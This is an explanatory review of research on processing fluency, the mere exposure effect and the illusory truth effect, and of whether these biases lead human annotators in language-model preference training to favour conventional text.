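# Processing fluency, mere exposure and the preference for familiar text

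## Processing fluency, annotation and the argument to be tested

Processing fluency is how easily a person takes in and understands something, and how easy it feels. Systematic research on it began in the 1980s, in the psychology of memory, and psychologists have since linked it to judgments of liking, truth, risk and trust. It is closely related to two better-known findings. In the mere exposure effect, people like a thing more after repeated contact with it. In the illusory truth effect, they rate claims they have met before as truer than new ones. Many psychologists explain both effects by fluency, because things are easier to take in when people have met them before. More recently, fluency has become relevant to training language models, because much of that training depends on human judgments of text.

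Annotators are paid to compare answers from language models. One might be given two answers to the question of why bread goes stale. The first reads: "Bread goes stale because its starch, which softened in the oven, slowly crystallises again and makes the crumb firm." The second reads: "An oven melts the crystals in starch. On the shelf they grow back, and the loaf sets around them." Both are nineteen words long, and the annotator checks them and finds both correct. The first answer is conventional, roughly what a cookery column would print, while the second is unusual and puts the same facts in a way the annotator has probably never seen.

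For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a public dataset of 40,476 comparisons, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had more than 6,400 annotators compare pairs of responses on a six-step scale, which ran from one response being "much better" to the other being "much better". The scale had no step for a tie, so annotators had to pick one response unless neither was valid. If they thought the two were tied, they were told to lean towards the shorter one, or to use their own judgment if the lengths matched.

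The annotator may prefer the unusual answer because it seems vivid, or the conventional one because it seems better suited to someone who only wanted to know about bread. Both are judgments about quality. But the conventional answer may also have been easier to read, and the annotator may take that ease as a sign that the answer is better. Psychologists call this misattribution, which means treating a feeling with one cause as information about something else.

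### From one choice to a trained model

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the usual procedure in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow requests. They then collect preference data, records of which response to a prompt people judged better, and use them to train a reward model, a second model that gives any response a score. Finally they adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. The standard reward model turns the gap between two scores, r(A) and r(B), into a probability that people prefer A:

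P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose annotators choosing between two equally good answers pick the conventional one 56 times in 100. The gap that best fits those choices is ln(56/44), or about 0.24 in favour of the conventional answer, and the last step of training then pushes the language model toward such answers. A small bias that most annotators share remains over many thousands of comparisons, while their random errors cancel out.

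Cleaning the data does not necessarily reduce a bias that annotators share, and it can make the bias worse. Wang and colleagues kept the three annotations per pair that agreed most, averaged them, rounded the result to a whole number, and excluded pairs that came out at zero from reward-model training. If three annotators each call one of the two answers "slightly better", a two-to-one split averages a third of a point and rounds to zero, so only pairs with unanimous verdicts remain. If each annotator independently has a 56% chance of choosing the conventional answer, all three choose it in 17.6% of pairs and all three choose the unusual one in 8.5%. The conventional answer therefore wins in 67% of the remaining pairs. This calculation applies the published rule to the simplest case, and real pairs often have more annotators and stronger verdicts, but it shows why agreement between annotators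 is not evidence against a shared bias.

The procedure assumes that a recorded choice reflects a preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) split this into separate assumptions: that the annotator has a preference between the responses, that the task captures it, and that pooling the answers recovers the true signal where annotators disagree. They grant that these assumptions probably hold when one response is clearly better. They worry about the other cases, especially choices that vary systematically with surface wording or order of presentation, features a model should not learn. An effect of fluency on annotators' choices would fall into this category.

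How often annotators face a near-tie depends on the prompt. Lambert gives the example of asking two commercial models for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Both wrote one, and no fact makes either poem the right answer. With prompts like that, a slight bias can decide many comparisons. The effect of any bias in human readers is also limited because some preference data comes from AI, though Lambert notes that the balance of human and AI preference data behind the latest models is unknown.

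### Fluency and its neighbours

A reader's judgment of a text can depend on its content and on how easy it was to read. Winkielman, Jasko and Yoo (2025), in *Fluency shapes evaluations*, call this ease fluency and distinguish two main kinds. Perceptual fluency is the ease of seeing or hearing the form of a stimulus, and a faint font or a strong accent lowers it. Conceptual fluency is the ease of grasping the meaning, which depends on context and on what the reader already knows. The two bread answers appear on one screen in one font, so any difference in ease between them is almost entirely conceptual. Experiments that vary the font therefore bear only indirectly on the annotator's situation.

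Winkielman and colleagues also distinguish ease that a person feels from ease that goes unnoticed. People notice the effort of deciphering a badly worded recipe in a hard-to-read font, but they recognise a friend's face quickly and usually notice nothing. Winkielman and colleagues argue that unnoticed ease can still sway a judgment. If so, asking annotators whether a response felt easy would miss part of the effect.

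Four other concepts are easy to confuse with fluency, and researchers in this field often use evidence about one of them to draw conclusions about another.

Familiarity comes from earlier contact with a text, not from how easy it is to read. A proverb on a bad photocopy is familiar but hard to read, while "The plumber left his umbrella on the bus" is easy to read even though nearly everyone is seeing it for the first time. However, a sentence that is easier to read than expected may feel familiar to someone who has never seen it before.

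Recognition is the judgment that one has seen a particular item before. A tenant may recognise a clause in a lease as the one they could not understand yesterday, and still not understand it today.

Readability is a property that researchers assign to a text, usually by formula. The best-known one, the Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level, gives the US school grade that should be able to read a passage. Ehara (2026), in *Interpreting Classical Readability Formulae as Surprisal*, writes it out:

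grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The formula counts only words, sentences and syllables. The conventional bread answer has one sentence of nineteen words and 27 syllables, which gives a grade of 8.6. The unusual answer has two sentences and 22 syllables, and scores 1.8. The formula therefore rates the unusual answer as easier by nearly seven years of schooling, though it does not feel that way to read. Scrambling the words within each sentence would make both answers hard to read without changing either score.

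The mismatch also appears in real news text. *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 ways of scoring readability, from the old formulas to current language models, against eye-movement records of 638 adults, 360 of them from an existing public dataset. The adults had read news paragraphs in original and simplified versions. All 20 methods were poor at predicting how much easier the simplified version was to read. Simple properties of words did better, and surprisal tended to do best. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the words before it, so it is high for unexpected words.

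Finally, typicality is how close something is to what is usual for its kind, so the same thing can be typical of one kind and atypical of another. Winkielman and colleagues describe experiments with androgynous faces, which are near the average for human beings but far from the average for men or for women. People liked these faces when their task was to detect faces, but disliked them when they had to sort faces by sex. Researchers usually count text as typical if a base model, which is a language model trained only to predict text, gives it high probability. Typical text can still be hard to read. For example, "Notwithstanding anything to the contrary herein" is predictable in a contract, but most people who are not lawyers have to read it twice.

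Winkielman and colleagues count familiarity and typicality among the causes of fluency. Both usually make processing easier, but a finding about either one is not enough by itself to support a conclusion about ease.

### How to read d and g

Psychologists report the strength of such effects as a standardised effect size, most commonly d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (the spread) of the ratings. If readers given a clear print of an essay rate it 4.8 on average on a seven-point scale, those given a faint print rate it 4.5, and the standard deviation is 1.5, then d = 0.3 / 1.5 = 0.2. A related measure, g, multiplies d by a number slightly below one, because small samples tend to exaggerate d. This correction is about 4% with 20 readers in total and negligible with 200.

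By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, but comparing pairs of ratings is more useful than these labels. If we draw one rating at random from each group of readers, and the ratings follow a bell curve, the rating for the clear print is higher 56% of the time when d is 0.2, 64% when it is 0.5 and 71% when it is 0.8. A small effect is therefore about the size of the lean in the bread example.

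When the same people rate both versions, some researchers calculate d by dividing the mean difference by the standard deviation of each person's differences instead of the standard deviation of the ratings. This d is not comparable with one based on the ratings. Also, an effect on ratings of single texts does not carry over directly to choices between two texts, where a large difference in quality can outweigh a small difference in ease of processing.

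### The argument in four premises

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, hold that annotators systematically favour conventional text, and they rest their explanation on this psychology: on mere exposure, on processing fluency, and on related ideas about what comes easily to mind and what fits existing expectations. They call these "well-established findings in cognitive psychology", and use the log-probability that a base model gives to a response as their stand-in for typicality. The part of the explanation that runs through ease of reading needs four premises:

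1. Text that a base model finds probable is easier for people to read.
2. Ease of reading raises liking, the perceived competence of the writer and the perceived truth of the text.
3. It still does so when people compare two texts carefully, side by side.
4. Annotators' preference for typical text comes from this effect of ease, and not from typical text being better.

The first three are matters of degree, and their sizes multiply. As an invented example, if a response that is one standard deviation more probable is 0.3 standard deviations easier to read, and one standard deviation of ease raises judged quality by 0.2, then the more probable response gains 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 standard deviations of judged quality through ease. It would be chosen about 52 times in 100 instead of 50. Two moderate effects can combine into a weak one, so it is not enough to show that each effect exists.

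Eye-tracking evidence supports Premise 1, but the legal example shows that text can be probable without being easy to read, and a base model has read far more contracts than the average annotator. Premise 2 combines three outcomes that need separate evidence. Annotators are asked to judge quality, which is closer to competence and truth than to liking. Ease of reading also doesn't always make judgments more favourable. Winkielman and colleagues report that consumers sometimes value a product less when its advertisement is in an easy-to-read font, presumably because they take the ease as a sign that the product is common.

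Premise 3 is about the setting. A participant who gives a quick rating to a single sentence has little basis for it except an impression. Wang and colleagues' annotators saw both responses, could search the internet to check facts, and had to justify each choice in 10 to 50 words. These conditions might lead them to notice an irrelevant feeling of ease and discount it. But seeing the harder text next to the easier one might also make a difference in ease more conspicuous.

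Premise 4 is the hardest to establish, because ease of understanding is often a real merit. Wang and colleagues told their annotators to generally prefer answers that are easier to understand. Words about clarity, relevance and structure appeared in 49.5% of the written justifications, about as often as words about correctness. An annotator who picks the clearer answer because a user will understand it is doing the job properly. The annotator would be biased if they took that clarity as evidence that the answer is also more accurate, or rewarded a stock phrase where a fresh one is just as clear.

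Typical text may also be better for reasons unrelated to ease of processing. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that neither high nor low predictability is enough to make a text good. People seldom write what a language model would rate as most probable, so a surprising text is not necessarily a bad one. But when developers make a model sample less probable words, the text gains little in judged novelty and loses more in coherence, and quality falls at both ends of the range. Annotators with no bias toward fluent text would therefore still reject many improbable responses because those responses were worse. To isolate the bias, a study has to compare responses that are equal in overall quality, not just in correctness.

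## Mere exposure: when repeated contact increases liking

Zhang and colleagues base part of their explanation on mere exposure. In most mere-exposure experiments, people see an item, such as a face or a made-up word, many times and then rate that same item. Annotators rarely see the same response twice but repeatedly see the same style, so mere exposure matters for annotation only if liking spreads from texts people have read to new texts in the same style.

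### Zajonc's correlations and experiments

Zajonc (1968), in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, proposed that repeated contact with a thing is enough to improve someone's attitude to it, even without a reward. The person only has to be able to perceive it.

Part of his evidence came from counts of words in print. He gave 100 students 154 pairs of opposites, such as "possible" and "impossible", and asked which word had the more favourable meaning. In 126 pairs, the word most students judged more favourable was also the more common one. Across 555 adjectives for describing people, likeability correlated at 0.83 with the logarithm of word frequency. He also found similar patterns for things. High-school students' liking for seven vegetables had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the tonnage farms produced.

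These correlations don't show that frequency causes liking. As Zajonc pointed out, people may like roses because there are many of them, but farmers may also grow many roses because people like them. Word counts are also hard to interpret because English seems to have more negative words than positive ones. In Zajonc's list the preferred words were on average 2.3 times as common as their opposites, but when a colleague asked students to sort adjectives into good and bad, the bad pile was about 2.3 times as large. People may therefore talk about good and bad things equally often, but use a wider range of words for the bad ones. Zajonc thought the letters of the alphabet were a clearer case. People's preferences for the look of letters correlated at 0.84 with how common the letters are, and the letter e isn't common in English because people like its shape.

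In an experiment, the researcher decides how often each person sees each item, which removes the doubt about cause and effect. Zajonc told 72 people that they were in a study of how to pronounce foreign words. He showed them seven-letter nonsense words on cards for about two seconds each, and they repeated each word aloud. Some words appeared once, others 2, 5, 10 or 25 times, and two did not appear at all. He then said the words were Turkish adjectives and asked people to guess, on a scale from 0 to 6, how good or bad each word's meaning was. All twelve words got higher average ratings from people who had seen them at least five times than from people who had seen them at most twice. Pleasant-sounding words could not have produced this result, because Zajonc showed each word often to some people and rarely or never to others.

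Frequent words might have been rated higher only because people had practised saying them. Zajonc therefore repeated the experiment with Chinese-like characters that people just looked at, and 11 of the 12 showed the same pattern. In a third experiment, he showed people yearbook photographs of men and asked how much they might like each man. Nine of the 12 faces showed the pattern.

Between no showings and 25, the average rating on a seven-point scale rose by about one point, from 2.56 to 3.61 for the words, from 2.67 to 3.78 for the characters and from 2.79 to 3.61 for the faces. People rated their liking only for the faces, since with the words and characters they were guessing at a meaning.

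Ratings rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of showings, so each tenfold increase added about the same amount. Zajonc used this pattern to explain why Amster and Glasman had found no effect when they repeated ordinary English words. If someone has already seen a word a thousand times, ten more showings add only 1% to the total. For the same reason, a few more paragraphs in a style familiar since school should have almost no effect on how much a reader likes it.

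### Does liking keep rising?

In *Exposure and Affect*, Bornstein (1989) meta-analysed the research from the twenty years after Zajonc's paper. He tested whether the effect depended on features of the experiments such as the type of item, its complexity and the order of presentation. One influential result was that the effect tended to be smaller when people recognised the repeated items better.

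Montoya, Horton and colleagues (2017), in *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect*, looked at how liking changes as the number of showings grows. They estimated 268 curves from 81 articles. The typical curve had a positive slope and a negative quadratic term, which can be written as

liking = a + b·n − c·n²

where n is the number of showings and b and c are positive. Liking peaks at n = b/(2c) and then falls, so the curve is an inverted U. As an invented example, if a = 3, b = 0.1 and c = 0.0025, liking climbs from 3 to a peak of 4 after 20 showings and is back at 3 after 40.

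The signs of b and c do not prove that liking fell within the range tested. A quadratic curve fitted to Zajonc's logarithmic rise, which slows but never reverses, would also have a positive slope and a negative quadratic term. If liking did fall, boredom is the obvious explanation. In *Headlines win elections*, Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues (2023) report from the earlier literature that the effect is reliable at about 10 showings and reverses for some kinds of item, especially after roughly 30 or more.

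Montoya and colleagues found the inverted U for all kinds of visual item, but not for sounds. It appeared whether people saw one item over and over or saw showings of several items mixed together. It also appeared when people gave their ratings after the whole series, and when each showing lasted less than ten seconds or more than a minute. It was missing at durations in between, which boredom alone does not easily explain. They concluded that no existing model accounts for the findings.

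Complexity may affect how soon people get bored. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne argued that people most enjoy a moderate level of arousal, and that novelty raises arousal. On this view, a complicated piece of music may be too arousing at first and become more pleasant as its novelty wears off, while a simple tune may soon become dull. Some early studies that Zajonc reviewed fit this idea. In one, students heard jazz and classical records once a week for 25 weeks, and their liking increased for the classical records but not for the jazz. In another, listeners disliked some unfamiliar rhythms at first, then came to like them, and grew indifferent with further repetition. Zajonc gave little weight to such studies because teachers often ran them in their own classes and students could hear each other's opinions.

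### Conditions that weaken the effect

Researchers disagree about whether noticing the repetition matters. Bornstein's result suggests that noticing weakens the effect, which fits the misattribution explanation, since someone who knows why a face seems familiar has less reason to take that feeling for liking. By contrast, *Mere Exposure Effects on Implicit Stimulus Evaluation*, by Van Dessel, Mertens and colleagues, reports that the effect was more robust when people accurately remembered how often they had seen each item. In three online experiments, 3,623 participants saw made-up words or unknown brands up to twelve times. The researchers then measured liking indirectly, for example by how quickly people could sort a word using the same key as for pleasant words. The effect appeared on two of the three indirect measures and was also more robust after relatively few showings.

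Van Dessel and colleagues also re-examined three earlier papers in which items flashed up for about a hundredth of a second, too briefly for people to report them. The evidence for an effect on indirect measures was weak in every test but one. In other work, the same researchers had found that telling people how often an item would appear could change their scores on such measures, even if the item was never shown. Some people may therefore infer that a common thing is safe or good without needing any feeling of ease.

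The effect of repeated contact also depends on what people see alongside an item. Pfister and colleagues had people click through 40 pages of an invented newspaper to follow share prices. Each page also had a headline that mentioned a politician called either Smith or Jones, and one name appeared in at least 95% of the headlines. People then voted for one of the two in an imaginary election. When the headlines were neutral to mildly positive, about 80% voted for the frequent name, judging by the effect size that the researchers used to plan their next experiment. The preference also appeared in two experiments with balanced or neutral news, but it disappeared when the news was clearly negative.

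This result concerns things shown alongside something unpleasant, rather than things people disliked from the start. Ratings of Zajonc's words, characters and faces all started slightly below the middle of the scale and still rose with repetition, so mild dislike does not prevent the effect. Pfister and colleagues also may not have measured liking. Voters rated the candidate who appeared more often as more active and assertive, and they may have reasoned that a politician who is always in the news must be energetic.

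Judging an item every time it appears may also suppress the effect. *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 40 young adults twice judged the same 40 photographs of buildings as beautiful or not beautiful. The share of "beautiful" verdicts did not change noticeably. Liu and colleagues point out that people in mere exposure studies usually look first and rate later, whereas people in studies of aesthetic fatigue rate continuously, and their ratings tend to fall. Two showings are a weak test, but annotators judge everything they read, so their work is closer to the fatigue studies.

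### A failure with faces, and a puzzle about rehearsal

In *Absence of a Mere-Exposure Effect in Older and Younger Adults* (2022), Chow, Rhodes and colleagues reported four experiments that found no effect. They had hoped to help older people settle into care homes by showing them photographs of staff and residents before the move. To check that this worked, they tested 92 to 96 people in each experiment, about half aged 18 to 35 and half 65 or over. Participants saw 24 faces one to seven times each and judged whether each was male or female. After a five-to-ten-minute questionnaire, they rated how much they would like each of 48 people, half of whom they had not seen before.

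Repetition made no detectable difference to liking in either age group. Chow and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The results were 16 to 79 times as probable if repetition had no effect as if it had one. The method could detect other differences, since both age groups preferred younger faces.

The experiments had a 90% chance of detecting a small-to-medium effect in each age group, but they could have missed a very small one. For the younger adults in the third experiment, the evidence against an effect was also slight, with a Bayes factor of 1.8. Chow and colleagues suggest that people may be reluctant to say that they like one stranger's face more than another's. Most participants had also noticed the repetition. Online testing is unlikely to explain the failure, because Pfister and colleagues and Van Dessel and colleagues found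 effects online. Faces also gave the least consistent result in Zajonc's experiments. The failure is therefore stronger evidence about faces than about text, but it shows that a careful study with standard methods can miss an effect that textbooks treat as dependable.

A different kind of problem comes from experiments in which two sets of items appear equally often but people like one set more. Kirby (2014), in *Mental Rehearsal Increases Liking for Repeatedly Exposed Stimuli*, asked students to keep four letters in mind and press a key whenever one of them appeared. Four other letters appeared just as often and needed no response. Afterwards the students preferred the letters they had kept in mind. To rule out the key press as the cause, Kirby ran a larger experiment, with 352 students in the analysis, in which half pressed the key for the other letters instead. Both halves preferred the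 letters they had kept in mind by about the same amount. When students chose the more attractive of two letters, d was 0.34, and on an indirect measure it was 0.84. With abstract pictures instead of letters, the figures were 0.91 and 1.07. These values of d use the spread of preference scores, not of ratings.

The standard fluency explanation is that people are more likely to mistake ease of processing for liking when they do not recognise the item. Students who hold four letters in mind for a whole task know where they have seen them, so the rehearsed letters should have gained less liking. Rehearsal is a form of repetition and may have made the letters still easier to process, but if so, recognition weakens the effect less than the fluency explanation implies. The rehearsed letters were also the ones that mattered for the task, which fits a rival view that repetition works by making things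 stand out. An increase in liking after repeated contact is therefore not enough to show that ease of processing caused it.

### From repeated items to new items of the same kind

Zajonc ended his paper by asking whether liking would spread to similar things people had not seen. Gordon and Holyoak (1983), in *Implicit Learning and Generalization of the "Mere Exposure" Effect*, tested this with an artificial grammar, a set of rules about which letters may follow which. Their rules permit the string XXRR, for example, but not XMRX. Earlier research had shown that people who study permitted strings can later judge whether new strings are permitted with better than chance accuracy, even when they cannot state the rules. They seem to learn mainly which pairs of letters occur and where.

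Participants saw 16 permitted strings five times each. One group tried to memorise them, while another just looked. Both groups then rated 24 new strings for liking from 1 to 7, and half of these strings broke the rules. The group that just looked did not hear that there were any rules until after the liking ratings. A third group rated the same 24 strings without having seen any examples. Their average ratings were:

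| Group | New strings that follow the rules | New strings that break the rules | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised examples (46 people) | 4.52 | 4.03 | 0.49 |
| Looked at examples (36 people) | 4.29 | 3.89 | 0.40 |
| Saw no examples (22 people) | 3.54 | 3.67 | −0.13 |

Nobody had seen any of these strings before, so the preference for permitted strings must have come from their resemblance to the examples. Compared with the group that saw no examples, people who just looked at them rated permitted strings 0.75 points higher, but they also rated strings that broke the rules 0.22 points higher. Some of the increase in liking therefore applied to letter strings in general.

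Gordon and Holyoak then used grids of 100 blue and orange squares. They made a standard grid at random and produced variants by switching the colour of some squares. Twenty people saw many variants but not the standard, and twenty others saw the standard over and over. Both groups liked new grids less the more they differed from the standard. People who had seen only variants liked the standard as much as people who had seen it many times. This result is the most like prose style, where readers meet many different examples and then judge a new one that is close to the average.

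Berlyne's theory implies that people who had grown bored with the standard should have preferred a grid that differed from it a little. Participants in the experiment showed no such preference, even after 40 showings. If the same holds for prose style, readers who have seen a lot of conventional prose do not necessarily start to want something fresher. However, Gordon and Holyoak said that a proper test of the theory would need a wider range of complexity and repetition.

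They also found no effect of exposure in a preliminary study that used one standard instead of two. In pilot work, the spread of liking to new grids disappeared when people had to rate more than about ten. An effect with that limit would have little influence on someone who rates responses all day.

In *Subliminal Mere Exposure*, Monahan, Murphy and Zajonc (2000) tested whether repeated exposure could also increase liking for unrelated things. They flashed images of either Chinese characters or random polygons at 150 students for five thousandths of a second each. Half the students saw five images five times each, and the other half saw 25 different images once. Another 55 students were shown no images. Students then rated images they had seen, new ones of the same kind and new ones of the other kind. Those who had seen repeated images gave higher ratings to all three. In a separate experiment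 with 74 students, mood was also better after repeated showings (3.67 on a five-point scale from sad to happy) than after single ones (3.21). The researchers concluded that repetition produces a diffuse good feeling that can spread to anything nearby.

A diffuse effect like this cannot bias a comparison between two responses. If reading familiar prose improves annotators' mood, they will think better of both the conventional answer and the unusual one. A bias requires liking specific to one kind of text. The students also showed some liking specific to the kind of image they had already seen. Across both exposure groups, new images of that kind averaged 2.94 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.56 for new images of the other kind. The difference held even for students who had seen 25 different images once each, which is how people normally encounter a style. But the images were flashed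 too briefly for students to see them consciously, and the doubts that Van Dessel and colleagues raise about such methods apply here too.

One of the older studies in Zajonc's review comes closer to testing style in the usual sense. The psychologist Abraham Maslow showed people 15 paintings by great masters on four days in a row. Six days later he mixed them with 15 others by the same artists, and people liked the paintings they had already seen more. This suggests that liking for a particular work can be stronger than any liking for its style, and annotators see only new works. Maslow did not compare the new paintings with works by artists his participants had not seen, so his result does not rule out some transfer.

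These experiments suggest that repeated exposure to a prose style could make it more likeable, but they do not establish that it does or how large the effect would be. They used letter strings and coloured grids that were meaningless and new to participants, whereas readers care about the content of prose and adults have been reading conventional prose for decades. By Zajonc's logarithmic rule, a few weeks of annotation would add almost nothing to their liking for conventional prose. Liking for a style that was new to readers, as AI prose once was to annotators, could change more quickly.

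Under the same rule, lifelong reading could affect which styles people like. If someone has read 100,000 passages in a conventional style and 1,000 in an unusual one, the ratio is 100 to 1, so the rule implies the same difference in liking as between 100 showings and one. But Zajonc tested no more than 25 showings and warned that the rule might not hold at higher numbers. If the inverted U applies to styles, that much repetition could even make the conventional one less attractive.

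Lifelong reading raises the same problem as Zajonc's correlations. Nobody assigned readers the styles they grew up with, and writers may use a conventional style often because it is clear, just as farmers may grow roses because people like them. To separate the effect of exposure from that of clarity, a researcher would have to give half the readers many texts in one style and the other half many texts in another, then ask everyone to rate new texts in both styles.

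## The illusory truth effect: when repeated claims seem truer

Repetition can make things more likeable, and it can also make claims seem truer. The second effect, called the illusory truth effect, is more directly relevant to annotation than mere exposure is, because annotators have to judge whether responses are correct.

### The standard experiment

*Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* traces the idea to a survey by Allport and Lepkin, who found that people believed rumours they had heard before more than unfamiliar ones. As with Zajonc's correlations, the causation could be reversed, since plausible rumours may spread further.

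The first experiment, reported in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity* (Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino, 1977), used 60 plausible statements that few college students would know to be true or false, on subjects such as politics, sport and the arts. One true statement was that lithium is the lightest metal, and one false statement was that the capybara is the largest marsupial (it is a rodent). In three sessions two weeks apart, people rated how certain they were that each statement was true or false. Some statements appeared in every session and others did not. Ratings rose for the repeated statements, whether they were true or false, and did not change for the others.

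Most later researchers have separated the first reading from the judgment of truth. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, began with 240 trivia statements and kept the 128 that people in a pilot study were least sure about. These included the statements that the area between the eyebrows is the glabella (true) and that a galactic year lasts 2,500 Earth years (false). People first sorted 64 of the statements by topic. They then rated 16 of those statements, mixed with 16 new ones, from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true). They rated a different set of 16 old and 16 new statements after a day, a week and a month. The illusory truth effect is the average rating of the old statements minus the average rating of the new ones. As in Zajonc's experiments, the items that were old for some people were new for others.

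In the immediate test, truth ratings averaged 4.80 for old statements and 4.12 for new ones. Across all four tests, 85% of the 567 people gave higher average ratings to the statements they had seen before. Henderson and colleagues had published their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, which makes this good evidence that the effect is real.

### How large is it?

In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) combined 366 effect sizes from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for signs of publication bias, they estimated an average g of 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). They excluded studies in which people encountered a claim several times before judging it, so the estimate is for one earlier exposure.

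The signs of bias were that small studies reported larger effects than big ones, and that few small studies had weak or negative results. This pattern would arise if researchers often left disappointing results unpublished. To correct for it, Ye and colleagues fitted an equation of this form to the results:

effect = b₀ + b₁ × (standard error)²

The standard error measures how imprecise a study is, so b₀ (0.37) estimates what a perfectly precise study would find. Ye and colleagues warn that the method becomes less accurate when results vary a lot between studies, as they do here.

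Missing data are another problem. For 136 of the 366 effect sizes, the original researchers had not reported standard deviations, so Ye and colleagues filled the gaps with values from other studies. Middle values gave the estimate of 0.37, and extreme values gave estimates from 0.35 to 0.44. In *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*, Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021) had given up on a meta-analysis of this literature because of such gaps. They argued that researchers who report standard deviations may also measure more precisely, so borrowing their standard deviations could exaggerate the effects in other studies. Trying extreme values answers part of this objection, but the average size of the effect is still less certain than its existence.

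Ye and colleagues also calculated averages for different kinds of claim and experiment:

| Claims or delay | Effect sizes | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statements, mostly trivia | 309 | 0.41 | 0.33 to 0.48 |
| News headlines | 43 | 0.17 | 0.01 to 0.34 |
| True claims | 83 | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.56 |
| False claims | 81 | 0.33 | 0.23 to 0.42 |
| Repeated in the same words | 350 | 0.36 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
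| Repeated in different words | 16 | 0.63 | 0.35 to 0.91 |
| Judged immediately | 135 | 0.46 | 0.35 to 0.56 |
| Judged after minutes to a day | 138 | 0.33 | 0.23 to 0.43 |
| Judged after two days to a week | 47 | 0.36 | 0.21 to 0.50 |
| Judged after more than a week | 41 | 0.25 | 0.06 to 0.44 |

The gap between trivia and headlines remained after Ye and colleagues accounted for other differences between the studies. Researchers usually pick trivia that people are unsure about, but have often picked headlines without that aim. Ye and colleagues also suggest that the look of a social media post may make readers more cautious.

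The gap between true and false claims disappeared after the same adjustment. Repetition therefore seems to increase belief in false claims about as much as in true ones.

The result for reworded claims is the most relevant to annotation, because annotators often see familiar claims in new words. The average effect for these claims comes from only 16 effect sizes and did not differ reliably from the average for exact repetition. But it is clearly above zero, so the effect occurs even when the wording changes. If ease of processing is the cause, at least some of that ease must come from the claim's meaning.

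Averaged across studies, the effect does not decline steadily with delay, but those studies also differed in materials and tasks. Henderson, Simons and Barr tested the same people at every delay, which is a better comparison. The difference between old and new statements shrank from 0.68 points immediately to 0.39 after a day, 0.27 after a week and 0.14 after a month. *Is it all about the feeling?* likewise reports two experiments in which the effect was larger after ten minutes than after a week. Reading a statement once therefore seems to have a small effect a month later, though people meet many claims more than once.

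### Repeating a claim up to 27 times

Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people little-known trivia, all of it true, and asked how interesting each statement was. In one experiment with 51 people, statements appeared up to nine times, and in another with 57 people they appeared up to 27 times. A week later, people rated these and new statements for truth on a scale from 1 to 6. The average ratings were:

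| Earlier showings | Up to nine | Up to 27 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | – |
| 5 | 4.49 | – |
| 7 | 4.49 | – |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | – | 4.72 |
| 27 | – | 4.87 |

The first showing added 0.51 points in one experiment and 0.62 in the other. The next eight together added about the same amount, and going from nine showings to 27 made no reliable difference.

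Hassan and Barber describe the curve as logarithmic, like the one Zajonc found for liking. A logarithm fitted their ratings better than a straight line, but the ratings levelled off faster than a logarithm would. They used the logarithm of the number of showings plus one, so each doubling of that sum should add the same amount to the rating. If the first showing adds 0.62 points, 27 showings should raise the rating to about 6.6, which is above the top of the scale, but the actual rating was 4.87. Most of the effect of repetition therefore comes early, and someone who has met a claim nine times may be almost as convinced as someone who has met it 27 times.

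Montoya and colleagues found that liking rose and then fell as the number of showings increased, but these truth ratings did not fall at high numbers of showings. They might fall if readers suspected a motive for the repetition. Hassan and Barber describe a study in which Koch and Zerback repeated a claim about microcredit up to seven times in a newspaper interview. Readers who saw the claim more often trusted the speaker less and were more likely to think he was trying to persuade them, which offset some of the gain in belief.

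Hassan and Barber report d = 1.00 for the experiment with up to nine showings, far above the average in the meta-analysis. The extra showings explain part of the gap, but d is also higher because it divides the average difference by the spread of participants' differences. That spread is especially small here because Hassan and Barber first averaged each person's ratings over many statements. Henderson, Simons and Barr found an immediate difference of 0.68 points, nearly as large as Hassan and Barber's 0.73, but it is only about 0.47 standard deviations of single ratings. An annotator judges one pair at a time, so 0.47 is the better guide.

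### People who know the answer

In *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, Schmidt and Heck (2026) tested whether repetition affects only people who don't know whether a claim is true. They used two sets of trivia. People in an earlier study had judged one set correctly 89% of the time and had done little better than chance on the other. A false claim of the better-known kind might be that Lyon is the capital of France.

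In their first experiment, Schmidt and Heck told one group that 30% of the statements were true. That group accepted well-known falsehoods 15% of the time when they were new and 25% when they were repeated. For little-known falsehoods, acceptance rose from 32% to 42%. Across three experiments, repetition raised acceptance of well-known falsehoods by 4 to 15 percentage points, though most people still rejected them.

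These figures do not prove that people ignored what they knew, because some participants will not have known the answers. Perhaps people search their memory first and go by repetition only if they find nothing. Alternatively, they may sometimes accept a familiar claim without searching at all, as Fazio and colleagues concluded in 2015 from an experiment of the same kind. Let K be the probability that a search finds the right answer, F the probability that someone goes by repetition when they could, and G the probability that they guess "true" when they have nothing to go on. The probability of accepting a repeated falsehood is then:

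- if knowledge comes first: (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]
- if repetition comes first: F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

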